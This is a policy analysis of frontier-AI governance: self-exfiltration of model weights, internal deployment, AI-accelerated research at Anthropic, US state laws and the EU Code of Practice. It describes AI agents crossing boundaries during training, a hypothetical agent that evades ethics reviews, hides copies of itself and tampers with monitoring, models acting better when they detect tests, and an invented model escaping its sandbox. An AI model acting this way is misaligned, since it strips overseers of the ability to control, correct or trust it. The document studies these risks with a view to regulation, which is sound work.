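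### Ability and inclination

The Fudan experiment and RepliBench measured ability, because the researchers told the models what to do. Apollo Research tested inclination, but under conditions that encouraged the behaviour. Real incidents are better evidence of inclination because nobody asked for the behaviour, though outsiders hear only about those that a developer notices and discloses.

The incidents show agents crossing boundaries during ordinary training, but not a model trying to preserve itself. The September agent was looking for answers to a search task, and a chatbot was a convenient place to ask. Copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights would not have helped. A different task might reward copying, for example one that an agent could finish faster with more copies of itself, so a model could attempt self-exfiltration without any wish to survive.

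Experiments can also understate a model's inclination to self-exfiltrate, because a model that recognises a test, as models increasingly do, might behave better than it would otherwise. A low rate in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the inclination is absent.

Even if an agent very rarely tries to copy its weights, it may do so several times during training. If it tried once in every 100,000 rollouts, a run with a million rollouts would include about ten attempts, while a test with a few hundred trials would probably include none. Until developers can measure such rare behaviour, it makes sense for them to assume that some agent will try and to focus on making the attempt fail.

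### Why an escaped copy has no deployer

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure "the systems they control". This would cover the original model well, but the developer does not control a self-exfiltrated copy, and no customer has chosen to use it. The copy is not a person or body that the AI Act could treat as a deployer, so a regulator could not order it to appoint a competent overseer or fine it for not doing so.

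Self-exfiltration differs from ordinary theft of weights. A criminal group that steals a model and runs it for profit is using the system under its own authority, so it probably counts as a deployer, although it is unlikely to comply with the Act. Someone who finds an escaped copy on a server and puts it to work could also become its deployer. Until then, the copy has no deployer, and the situation is worse than with open weights, because a published model at least runs where a person has installed it.

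The cloud company that rents out the server comes closest to control of the copy. It can switch the machine off, but it may see only a paying customer whose program uses a lot of computing power. Renting out computers does not by itself make the company a deployer. If the copy is running on hacked machines, their owners may not know it is there.

After an escape, the developer can still help hosts recognise the copy and, if the model is subject to Article 55, must report the escape to the AI Office if it amounts to a serious incident. But finding every copy may be impossible. Article 55's cybersecurity duty is more useful because it applies before an escape, to the machines that hold the weights and that the developer controls. The best remaining obstacle that doesn't depend on the developer may be the identity checks that models in RepliBench struggled to pass, but the AI Act does not require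 cloud companies to run them.

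## Models used inside the company that built them, 2025–2026

A model can do harm without leaving its developer's computers. While a company is the only user of its own model, nobody outside can check how well the company oversees it. METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, explained in early 2025 why this worried them. Since then, at least one leading company has come to rely on its own models for a substantial share of its research.

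### Why testing before release comes too late

In January 2025, the leading laboratories' safety policies mostly committed them to testing models before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before sale works for those products because they mainly endanger their users. But a powerful model can endanger outsiders as soon as it exists, so a test shortly before release can come too late. Thieves may copy the model, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training.

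The essay also argues that training is harder to reverse than public release or internal use. A company can take a model offline if customers misuse it, and can stop its own staff from using it if they cause trouble, but the weights are still worth stealing after training ends. METR therefore wanted laboratories to secure their weights before developing more powerful models. It pointed out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

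METR still considered tests before release necessary, since they can catch dangers from customers. But it also wanted laboratories to forecast what a planned model could do, test for dangerous capabilities before many employees used it, and publish their rules for handling unreleased models. The essay reported no incidents, only reasoning about what could go wrong. By July 2026 there was a clear example, when OpenAI's employees encountered failures in a long-running model that the company's tests had missed.

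### Theft, misuse, sabotage and hidden acceleration

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, examined how an internal model might differ from the version customers get. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may also have access no customer would get, such as permission to change the company's code. Companies publish little about how they limit this access, and Stix and colleagues say their description is partly speculative.

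The simplest danger is theft of a model's weights. A company's best model may be one it has never released, which makes its weights especially attractive to a foreign intelligence service or a competitor. A thief can remove the safeguards, as users of open-weight models can. Good protection takes money and time. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list isolated development networks, special hardware to keep the weights from leaving, and monitoring for disloyal staff. They argue that a company racing its rivals has strong reasons to economise on them.

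An employee could also misuse a model that outsiders cannot reach. A helpful-only model would help a disgruntled engineer plan a cyberattack without objecting. An employee who can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request, could tell the model to favour that employee's interests. Stix and colleagues describe a more extreme scenario, in which a few executives use a secret model to influence the public and eventually seize power from an elected government. A sufficiently capable model would let them do this with few conspirators, whereas a traditional coup needs many, any of whom might refuse or talk. There is no public evidence of any such plot. A cyberattack by a disgruntled engineer is a more immediate concern, because the necessary hacking skills already exist.

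In sabotage, the model itself would work against its developer. Stix and colleagues imagine an agent assigned to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it more resources and independence. It then meets obstacles such as lengthy ethics reviews and people who want to change its goal. When it quietly gets round one of these obstacles, its work goes faster, and training reinforces the behaviour. After many repetitions, the agent may routinely evade oversight. It could then hide copies of itself, tamper with the monitoring or spoil safety research that might expose it.

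The later steps are conjecture. They require a model to pursue a hidden goal over a long period, and the evidence that models might do so comes mostly from contrived experiments, including Apollo's own. The first step has better support, since ROME and the OpenAI agent that questioned a chatbot both crossed boundaries during ordinary training.

AI could also speed up AI research inside a company without outsiders seeing it. A model can help design a successor that is better at research, and that successor can then help design the next model. If the gains come from better software, they need little new hardware, so outsiders who track chips and data centres would miss them.

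Stix and colleagues illustrate the effect with a short calculation. Algorithms improve by about a factor of three each year, meaning that developers can reach the same performance with a third of the training compute. Suppose internal AI raised the yearly factor to nine. The time *t*, in years, needed for an ordinary year's progress would then be:

9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 0.5

This doubles the speed of progress, since the company makes a year's progress in six months, though they call it tripling the rate. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, with an ordinary year's progress taking four months. METR estimated a similar speedup at Anthropic a year and a half later, though it measured the models' capabilities rather than the efficiency of their algorithms.

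### How long companies use models before release

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Stix and colleagues note. The company finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 but did not release it until early 2024. A long delay can reflect caution, and OpenAI used some of that time for safety research. More recently, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

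Six weeks sounds safer than six months, but a company can now do far more with a model in that time. In six weeks, the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem would put in:

10,000 × 42 days ÷ 365 ≈ 1,150 years of work

GPT-4 could help engineers write code in 2022, but it could not have worked on its own for long. How long a company used a model internally is therefore a poor measure of risk unless one also knows how many copies were running and what they were allowed to do.

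### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't show how much faster the company had become, because Claude's share could rise without any speedup if it took over only tasks that weren't delaying other work.

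*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an eleven-week investigation by a small METR team into how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic without AI's help would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as it had in the earlier period.

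The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on a later METR study that included tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is probably more like these tasks than like a coding test, so human judgement may still limit the pace. However, METR's team at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

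Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited a new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, though, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report and METR's assessment cover different companies and use different methods, so both could be right. Together they suggest that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research.

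Outsiders might also miss an acceleration because they see only released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, makes this point about Anthropic. Including the company's unreleased models rules out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at its public models could still argue for that view. Stix and colleagues had warned about this invisibility, which in this case occurred at a company that let an outsider look.

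### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the questions and their framing.

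Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have led most readers to assume a lower figure than the company's own estimate.

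METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

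Readers cannot fully check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's publications, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason for anyone who fears a race, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also gave METR this access voluntarily and could refuse next time.

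### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the main US and EU frontier AI laws and bills of 2025 treat internal models.

Product laws usually apply when a company sells or deploys something. An agent that writes training code for its successor does useful work every day but is also part of a research project, so the company can choose whether to describe it as deployed or as research. In the EU, lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses.

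A second gap is that the laws require companies to assess a model at fixed points, while an internal model keeps changing. Customers want a product to stay stable, so its developer releases it in distinct versions. Inside the company, engineers can train a model further on the company's own code, give it new tools, connect it to other models or split it into variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that the company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. Each change may look too small to report, but sixty changes that each improved the system's performance by 1% would improve it by about 82% in total (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82).

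The third gap is that only the company knows what it is running. Public models get complaints, press coverage and independent tests, but an internal model may get none of these. A regulator may have the power to demand documents from companies the law covers, but need those documents to find out which companies are covered. Other industries have dealt with this problem. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their clinical trial plans before the trials begin.

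### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The main duties on internal use apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

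These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must review their assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper describe most of the other differences between the two laws.

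| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Every three months |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Reporting an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
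| Protection for whistleblowers | Covers staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws largely close the gap in scope, because a company can't avoid them merely by keeping a model to itself. But neither defines "extensively", so a company can decide for itself whether, for example, a two-month trial of a new agent by fifty engineers counts.

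Because of the revenue threshold, a laboratory with a very capable internal model but hardly any revenue could also have none of the duties reserved for large developers. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence.

The laws do less to address constant changes to models. Quarterly summaries are more frequent than most required reports, but Mythos Preview's six weeks of known internal use could have fallen entirely between two of them. Between summaries, the company uses its own criteria to decide when a change to a model calls for new disclosures. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a better rule in their guide for companies reporting under these laws and the EU's code. A company would issue a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

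The widest gap is still in information. The states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives them a way to verify what a company writes. A summary could repeat Anthropic's public sentence from August and omit the less certain private estimate. New York's register will list the companies officials can ask, but not the models those companies are running. California relies more on employees to speak up, and they must recognise the problem and risk their careers to do so. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the upper group, so it is unlikely to worry the largest ones.

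### Bills before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would give the Department of Energy access to code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying models that do not comply, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could therefore keep a powerful model internal for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, without triggering the ban. The department would also need to know that a company was covered before it could request access.

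By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three further proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the publication Transformer, describes them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. METR's objection also applies to this bill, because OpenAI could have used GPT-4 internally for nearly six months before needing approval.

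The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to dealing with internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the nuclear regulator places inspectors at power plants. Evaluators who saw a model every week would not have to wait for the company to decide a change was worth reporting. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a laboratory working at twice the old pace would make three years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

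### Duties on the company as a whole

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposed regulating the company that develops frontier AI instead of a particular model or use. The rules could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research passed a certain level. Bank supervisors similarly look at how the whole bank handles risk and do not approve each loan.

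Placing duties on the company would suit internal deployment because those duties would cover its security, its staff's access and its research agents. A regulator would not have to settle whether an agent was research or a product, or whether the latest version counted as a new model. A spending threshold would also cover a laboratory that spends billions on research but has no revenue. California has adopted part of the idea, since its threshold for large developers depends on revenue as well as compute.

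To know what happens inside a regulated company, a supervisor would still need access, expertise and the power to verify what the company reports. General duties can also be vague. It is harder for a court to tell whether a company managed its risks well than whether it reported an incident within 72 hours. A small company that found a much cheaper way to train models might stay below any spending threshold.

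### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Companies can also take precautions that no law requires. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Stix and colleagues had warned that a company would want to replace its research model as soon as a better one was ready, leaving too little time for checks. The wait gives staff a set period to look for signs of sabotage before the model influences its successor.

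However, METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, so outsiders could not complete a comparable assessment in the two weeks before the research began. The wait also doesn't prevent theft, which is possible from the first day, and it is unclear what happens when engineers substantially modify an older model. Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and a rival that doesn't wait gains up to two weeks with each new model.

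The measures Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 would cover more of the dangers. Companies would test models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, before any internal use. They would give employees only the access they need and have a dedicated board supervise internal deployment. They would also share information about internal models with selected government agencies and draw up emergency plans with them. A company could adopt all of these measures now, but competition gives it a reason to wait for others to do so first.

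### The burden on research

Kwon and Casper acknowledge that rules for internal models could burden legitimate research and discourage beneficial experiments if the line between research and deployment is badly drawn. Safety researchers use helpful-only models, and some build models with deliberate faults to study them. A law that required every internal model to have the safeguards of a public one would hamper their work. Detailed reports could also leak trade secrets to competitors.

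High thresholds answer part of this objection, since a university could hardly afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. But the law still has to distinguish experiments from regular use inside a large company. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at a system's function: whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Alternatively, the duties could begin once the company has used a certain total amount of computing power to run the model. Function is a better guide to danger, but a regulator would depend on the company's answers. Computing power is easier to verify, but some heavily used models are harmless and some dangerous ones need little computing power. A law could use computing power to decide which models a company must report and function to decide what safeguards those models need, which would exempt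 small experiments from both requirements.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nor is there any settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. These gaps are a good reason to require companies to disclose their evidence before the law fixes detailed safety standards. Disclosure is also one of the lighter burdens on research, because a careful company will already have collected much of the evidence. Anthropic had written down its less certain estimate by August and could have given it to a regulator without running new experiments.

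## The Commission's guidelines and Code of Practice, 2025

The EU already has a channel for laboratories to report worrying risk estimates, and two texts from July 2025 describe when such evidence is due and in what form. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July, sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines, dated 18 July, explain which models and companies have those duties.

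Neither the guidelines nor the Code of Practice is law. The European Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will base its enforcement on them. A laboratory that ignores the guidelines is therefore relying on the court to disagree with the Commission.

### When a model's life begins

Under the recitals behind Article 55, providers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. The Act does not define that lifecycle, and developers can easily make its boundaries unclear by compressing a network, training a smaller one on its outputs or merging the weights of two versions. If each result counted as a new model, a laboratory could use a version it had not assessed.

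The Commission therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", so it excludes smaller experiments done beforehand. It includes all later work on the model by the provider or on the provider's behalf. The one-third rule applies to changes made by anyone else.

A provider must document each model it places on the market and keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. It must also assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A model in training is treated as the same model that is later released, so the provider cannot put off the assessment until training is finished. This partly addresses Kwon and Casper's worry about internal models that change every day, because the small changes all belong to one model with one continuing assessment.

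For one safeguard, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, the lifecycle starts too late.

Notification can come earlier, because providers should estimate their training compute before training starts. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that expected to use 8 × 10^24 operations might end up using 1.04 × 10^25 and cross the threshold. It must therefore keep counting during training. A provider also can't leave the upper tier by promising good safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing and mitigating.

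### The safety framework

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote three drafts of the Code before the final version, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for those in the upper tier. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments in that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* and divided them into numbered measures.

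A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, which describes how the whole company manages systemic risk. The framework defines levels of risk and the precautions each level calls for. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

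Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess and mitigate risk "along the entire model lifecycle" and run "lighter-touch model evaluations", which may be automated, at trigger points they choose. These points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access. Signatories must carry out a full assessment at least before release, and again if something important changes.

The Code also makes particular people responsible for risks. A company can satisfy this part by having a board committee oversee risk management and making a senior executive, such as the head of research, answerable for the risks. Another executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors the work. In a laboratory that uses its own model, this executive comes closest to the independent check that a customer would otherwise provide, but is still employed by the laboratory. Providers evidently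 needed help with these roles, and in October 2026 the European Commission published a detailed checklist in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Loss of control and automated research

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists self-replication, deception and a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among its possible origins.

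A longer list covers sources of risk, which are factors that might give rise to it. Some are abilities, such as evading human oversight, self-replicating and automating AI research and development. Others depend on the setting, including access to tools, how the provider releases the model and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

This list also includes the level of human oversight. Under Article 14, the vendor makes oversight possible for the recruiter who uses its software, whereas the Code says a provider must consider how much oversight a model has even if no deployer exists yet.

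The Code lists automated research as a source of risk, not as one of the four risks themselves. Signatories must set measurable levels for each of the four risks, but they only have to consider sources as part of their analysis. A laboratory that used AI to improve its models twice as fast, while its staff kept firm control, could conclude that its risk of losing control had not grown. That conclusion would be hard to defend if the faster pace also gave staff less time to check each new model, but the Code sets no limit on the pace itself.

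### Testing and the decision to proceed

For the full assessment, testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They must match the skill of the people who might misuse it and guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. They should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, about a third of the time METR needed to assess Anthropic.

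Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than a model already judged safe, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if the risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by others, so the condition also applies when engineers want to use a new agent inside the company.

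This sentence does more than any other in the Code to address hazards before release, because it makes continuing a training run conditional on a judgement about risk. But the measures the Code lists are mostly for products. They include withholding a model from the market, restricting, withdrawing or recalling it, adding safeguards, and reassessing the risks, but not pausing a training run. A provider with a dangerous agent in training could hardly comply without a pause, but it must infer this from the general rule.

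### Security against the model itself

Signatories must define which attackers their security should withstand. The minimum includes outside criminals about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It also includes insiders, defined to cover "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", so a signatory must plan for attacks by its own model as well as by its employees.

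The Code's security measures address the first two steps of self-exfiltration, getting access to the weights and transferring them. Sandboxes and virtual machines separate the model from the systems around it, and only authorised people and software may access the weights. The company keeps a register of everywhere it stores them, and an alert goes off if someone copies them to an unmanaged device. The company should also make theft through software connections harder, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Companies may use other methods that achieve the same aims.

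These duties end when the provider publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, since a thief could download the better one. That reasoning works for theft but not for a model that breaks out of its sandbox, because a less capable agent can still attack someone else's server. For such an agent, the provider would have to rely on the Code's more general commitment to safety measures, which doesn't specifically mention sandboxes.

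### The model report

The provider must give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the provider has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The provider therefore has to tell the AI Office about research it has delegated to the model.

The provider must also justify its decision to proceed and name the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", together with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator can thus read some of the model's inputs and outputs, whereas California and New York receive summaries. Under the same measure, the provider must state how it intends "to further develop the model over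 the next six months", including with the help of other AI models.

Providers may not redact the AI Office's copy of the report unless national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary. Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up would belong in the report, though the Code calls for a description of the model's use in research rather than a figure.

### Deadlines for incidents

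The deadline for a first report depends on the type of incident. It runs from the day the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
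| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider sends its reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code defines self-exfiltration more broadly than its ordinary meaning. The definition includes a model gaining access to its weights in secure storage, even if it never sends them anywhere. If a barrier stops the model before it gains access, the provider should take the near miss into account in its risk assessment, but no deadline applies.

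The Commission reads the Act's own reporting duty as covering self-exfiltration, so companies that haven't signed the Code must report it too. The five-day limit comes from the Code, though, and the Act only requires a report "without undue delay".

### One model from plan to release

Suppose a laboratory that has signed the Code plans its first upper-tier model, called Heron, and always uses the last permitted day.

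| Date | Event | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The laboratory settles on a run of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Notification with the compute estimate and its method, by 18 January | Commission |
| 18 January | It sends the notification | An approved framework by 15 February, and access to it by 22 February | AI Office |
| 1 February | Pre-training and the lifecycle begin | Continuous assessment, with lighter tests at trigger points | Nobody outside |
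| 22 April | Reinforcement learning begins | Lighter tests, if the framework makes this a trigger point | Nobody outside |
| 9 June | Staff find that Heron left its sandbox and read part of its weight file | First incident report by 14 June | AI Office |
| 25 June | The laboratory resolves the incident | Final incident report by 24 August | AI Office |
| 1 July | Staff begin using Heron for research | Lighter tests, if the framework makes this a trigger point | Nobody outside |
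| 2–27 August | Company and outside testers evaluate Heron | The decision on whether the risks are acceptable | Nobody outside yet |
| 15 September | Customers get access through an API | Full model report | AI Office |
| 15 March 2028 | Heron has been on the market for six months | Updated report, if Heron is still among the company's most capable models and has changed | AI Office |
| 15 September 2028 | Heron has been on the market for a year | A review of the framework | AI Office, if the framework changes |

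If the AI Office believes the laboratory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report on release day and wait another 15 business days, until 6 October, for the rest. The interim report must already explain why the risks are acceptable.

Without the incident in June, the AI Office might have received nothing about Heron for 205 days, from 22 February to 15 September. It would have had a compute figure and a framework describing the company's general procedures. The company's staff would have been using Heron for research for the last eleven weeks of that period. The Commission encourages informal cooperation during training, so officials may well hear more, but the Code doesn't require the company to tell them.

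If the laboratory decided never to sell Heron, the full report might never be due. That depends on whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market, and lawyers disagree about that.

### What the provider decides for itself

The Code requires a signatory to measure its risks but contains no figures for how much risk is acceptable. For example, two laboratories' models might each succeed in 30% of attempts at a self-replication test. One laboratory might have set the level for extra precautions at 10% and the other at 50%, and both could comply if they justified their choices. Each signatory needs at least one level that its model has not yet reached, so if the model reaches the top level, the signatory has to define a higher one.

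This freedom is defensible, because nobody has a settled method for converting a test score into a probability of disaster, and a fixed number in a 2025 text might already be out of date. The Code also makes it harder for a company to change its framework quietly, because every new version needs a log explaining how and why it was changed. Still, a company under commercial pressure sets the standard by which it judges its own model, and the AI Office needs enough expertise to notice when that standard is too lenient.

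According to its opening pages, the Code is a guide, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies draw up at the Commission's request, would give providers a legal presumption of conformity. Until those standards exist, signing the Code has practical advantages, since the Commission will concentrate on whether a signatory keeps its commitments and may reduce a fine because of them.

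Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that refuses still has every duty in the Act and must show compliance another way. The Commission has made this more laborious than signing. It expects the provider to report its own measures and explain how they comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

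### Signatories by late 2026

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first 26 signatures on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 in February 2026. By September, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which has signed only the safety and security chapter. New signatures can take time to appear there, but that wouldn't explain a fall. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were still on the list.

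Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have not signed it either, so the most prominent Chinese developers of open-weight models remain outside it. Their absence matters most for the decision to publish weights, which the safety chapter would otherwise require them to justify for any upper-tier model.

Signatories now deal regularly with the AI Office over the Code, and the Office chairs a taskforce on how to apply it. In July 2026, the taskforce discussed the safety and copyright chapters at its fourth meeting (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). Two weeks later, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI explained how its safety work follows the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

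### Industry's objections and the drafters' answers

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter.

Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. A recital of the Act mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, whereas the Code normally requires external testing. The Code's measures also apply throughout development, while the Act is less clear about how far its duties reach before release. The objection would be much stronger if the Code were compulsory, but a company that thinks the Code goes too far can meet the Act's requirements in another way, as Meta has chosen to do.

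Google has reason to be careful about trade secrets. The model report should cover any new architecture or training technique that materially changes the risks, and a competitor would pay a great deal for that information. The drafters respond that EU law obliges the AI Office to keep it confidential, and that companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary. These measures protect against publication, but hackers could still steal the information by breaking into the AI Office.

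The drafters addressed the burden on companies before Meta announced its refusal. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to report on it. Smaller signatories may give less detail, and a model no riskier than one already judged safe needs fewer tests.

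That answer depends on the number staying small. The drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or give providers a quick way to contest their classification. The amendments of July 2026 left the threshold unchanged. If it stays there, the complaint about burden will become more convincing each year, because the Code's most demanding procedures will apply to models they were not written for.

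The Commission has acted on some of the drafters' other requests. They wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched one, along with a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. They also wanted regular updates, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, but in August 2026 the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36.

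## Whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses, 2025–2026

In the invented timetable for Heron, the laboratory must give the AI Office a full report on 15 September 2027 because customers get the model that day. If the laboratory instead cancels the release and keeps Heron for its own staff, the question is whether the AI Act covers the model at all. People often confuse this question of coverage with a question of timing, which is whether the provider's duties already applied during training if Heron does go on sale.

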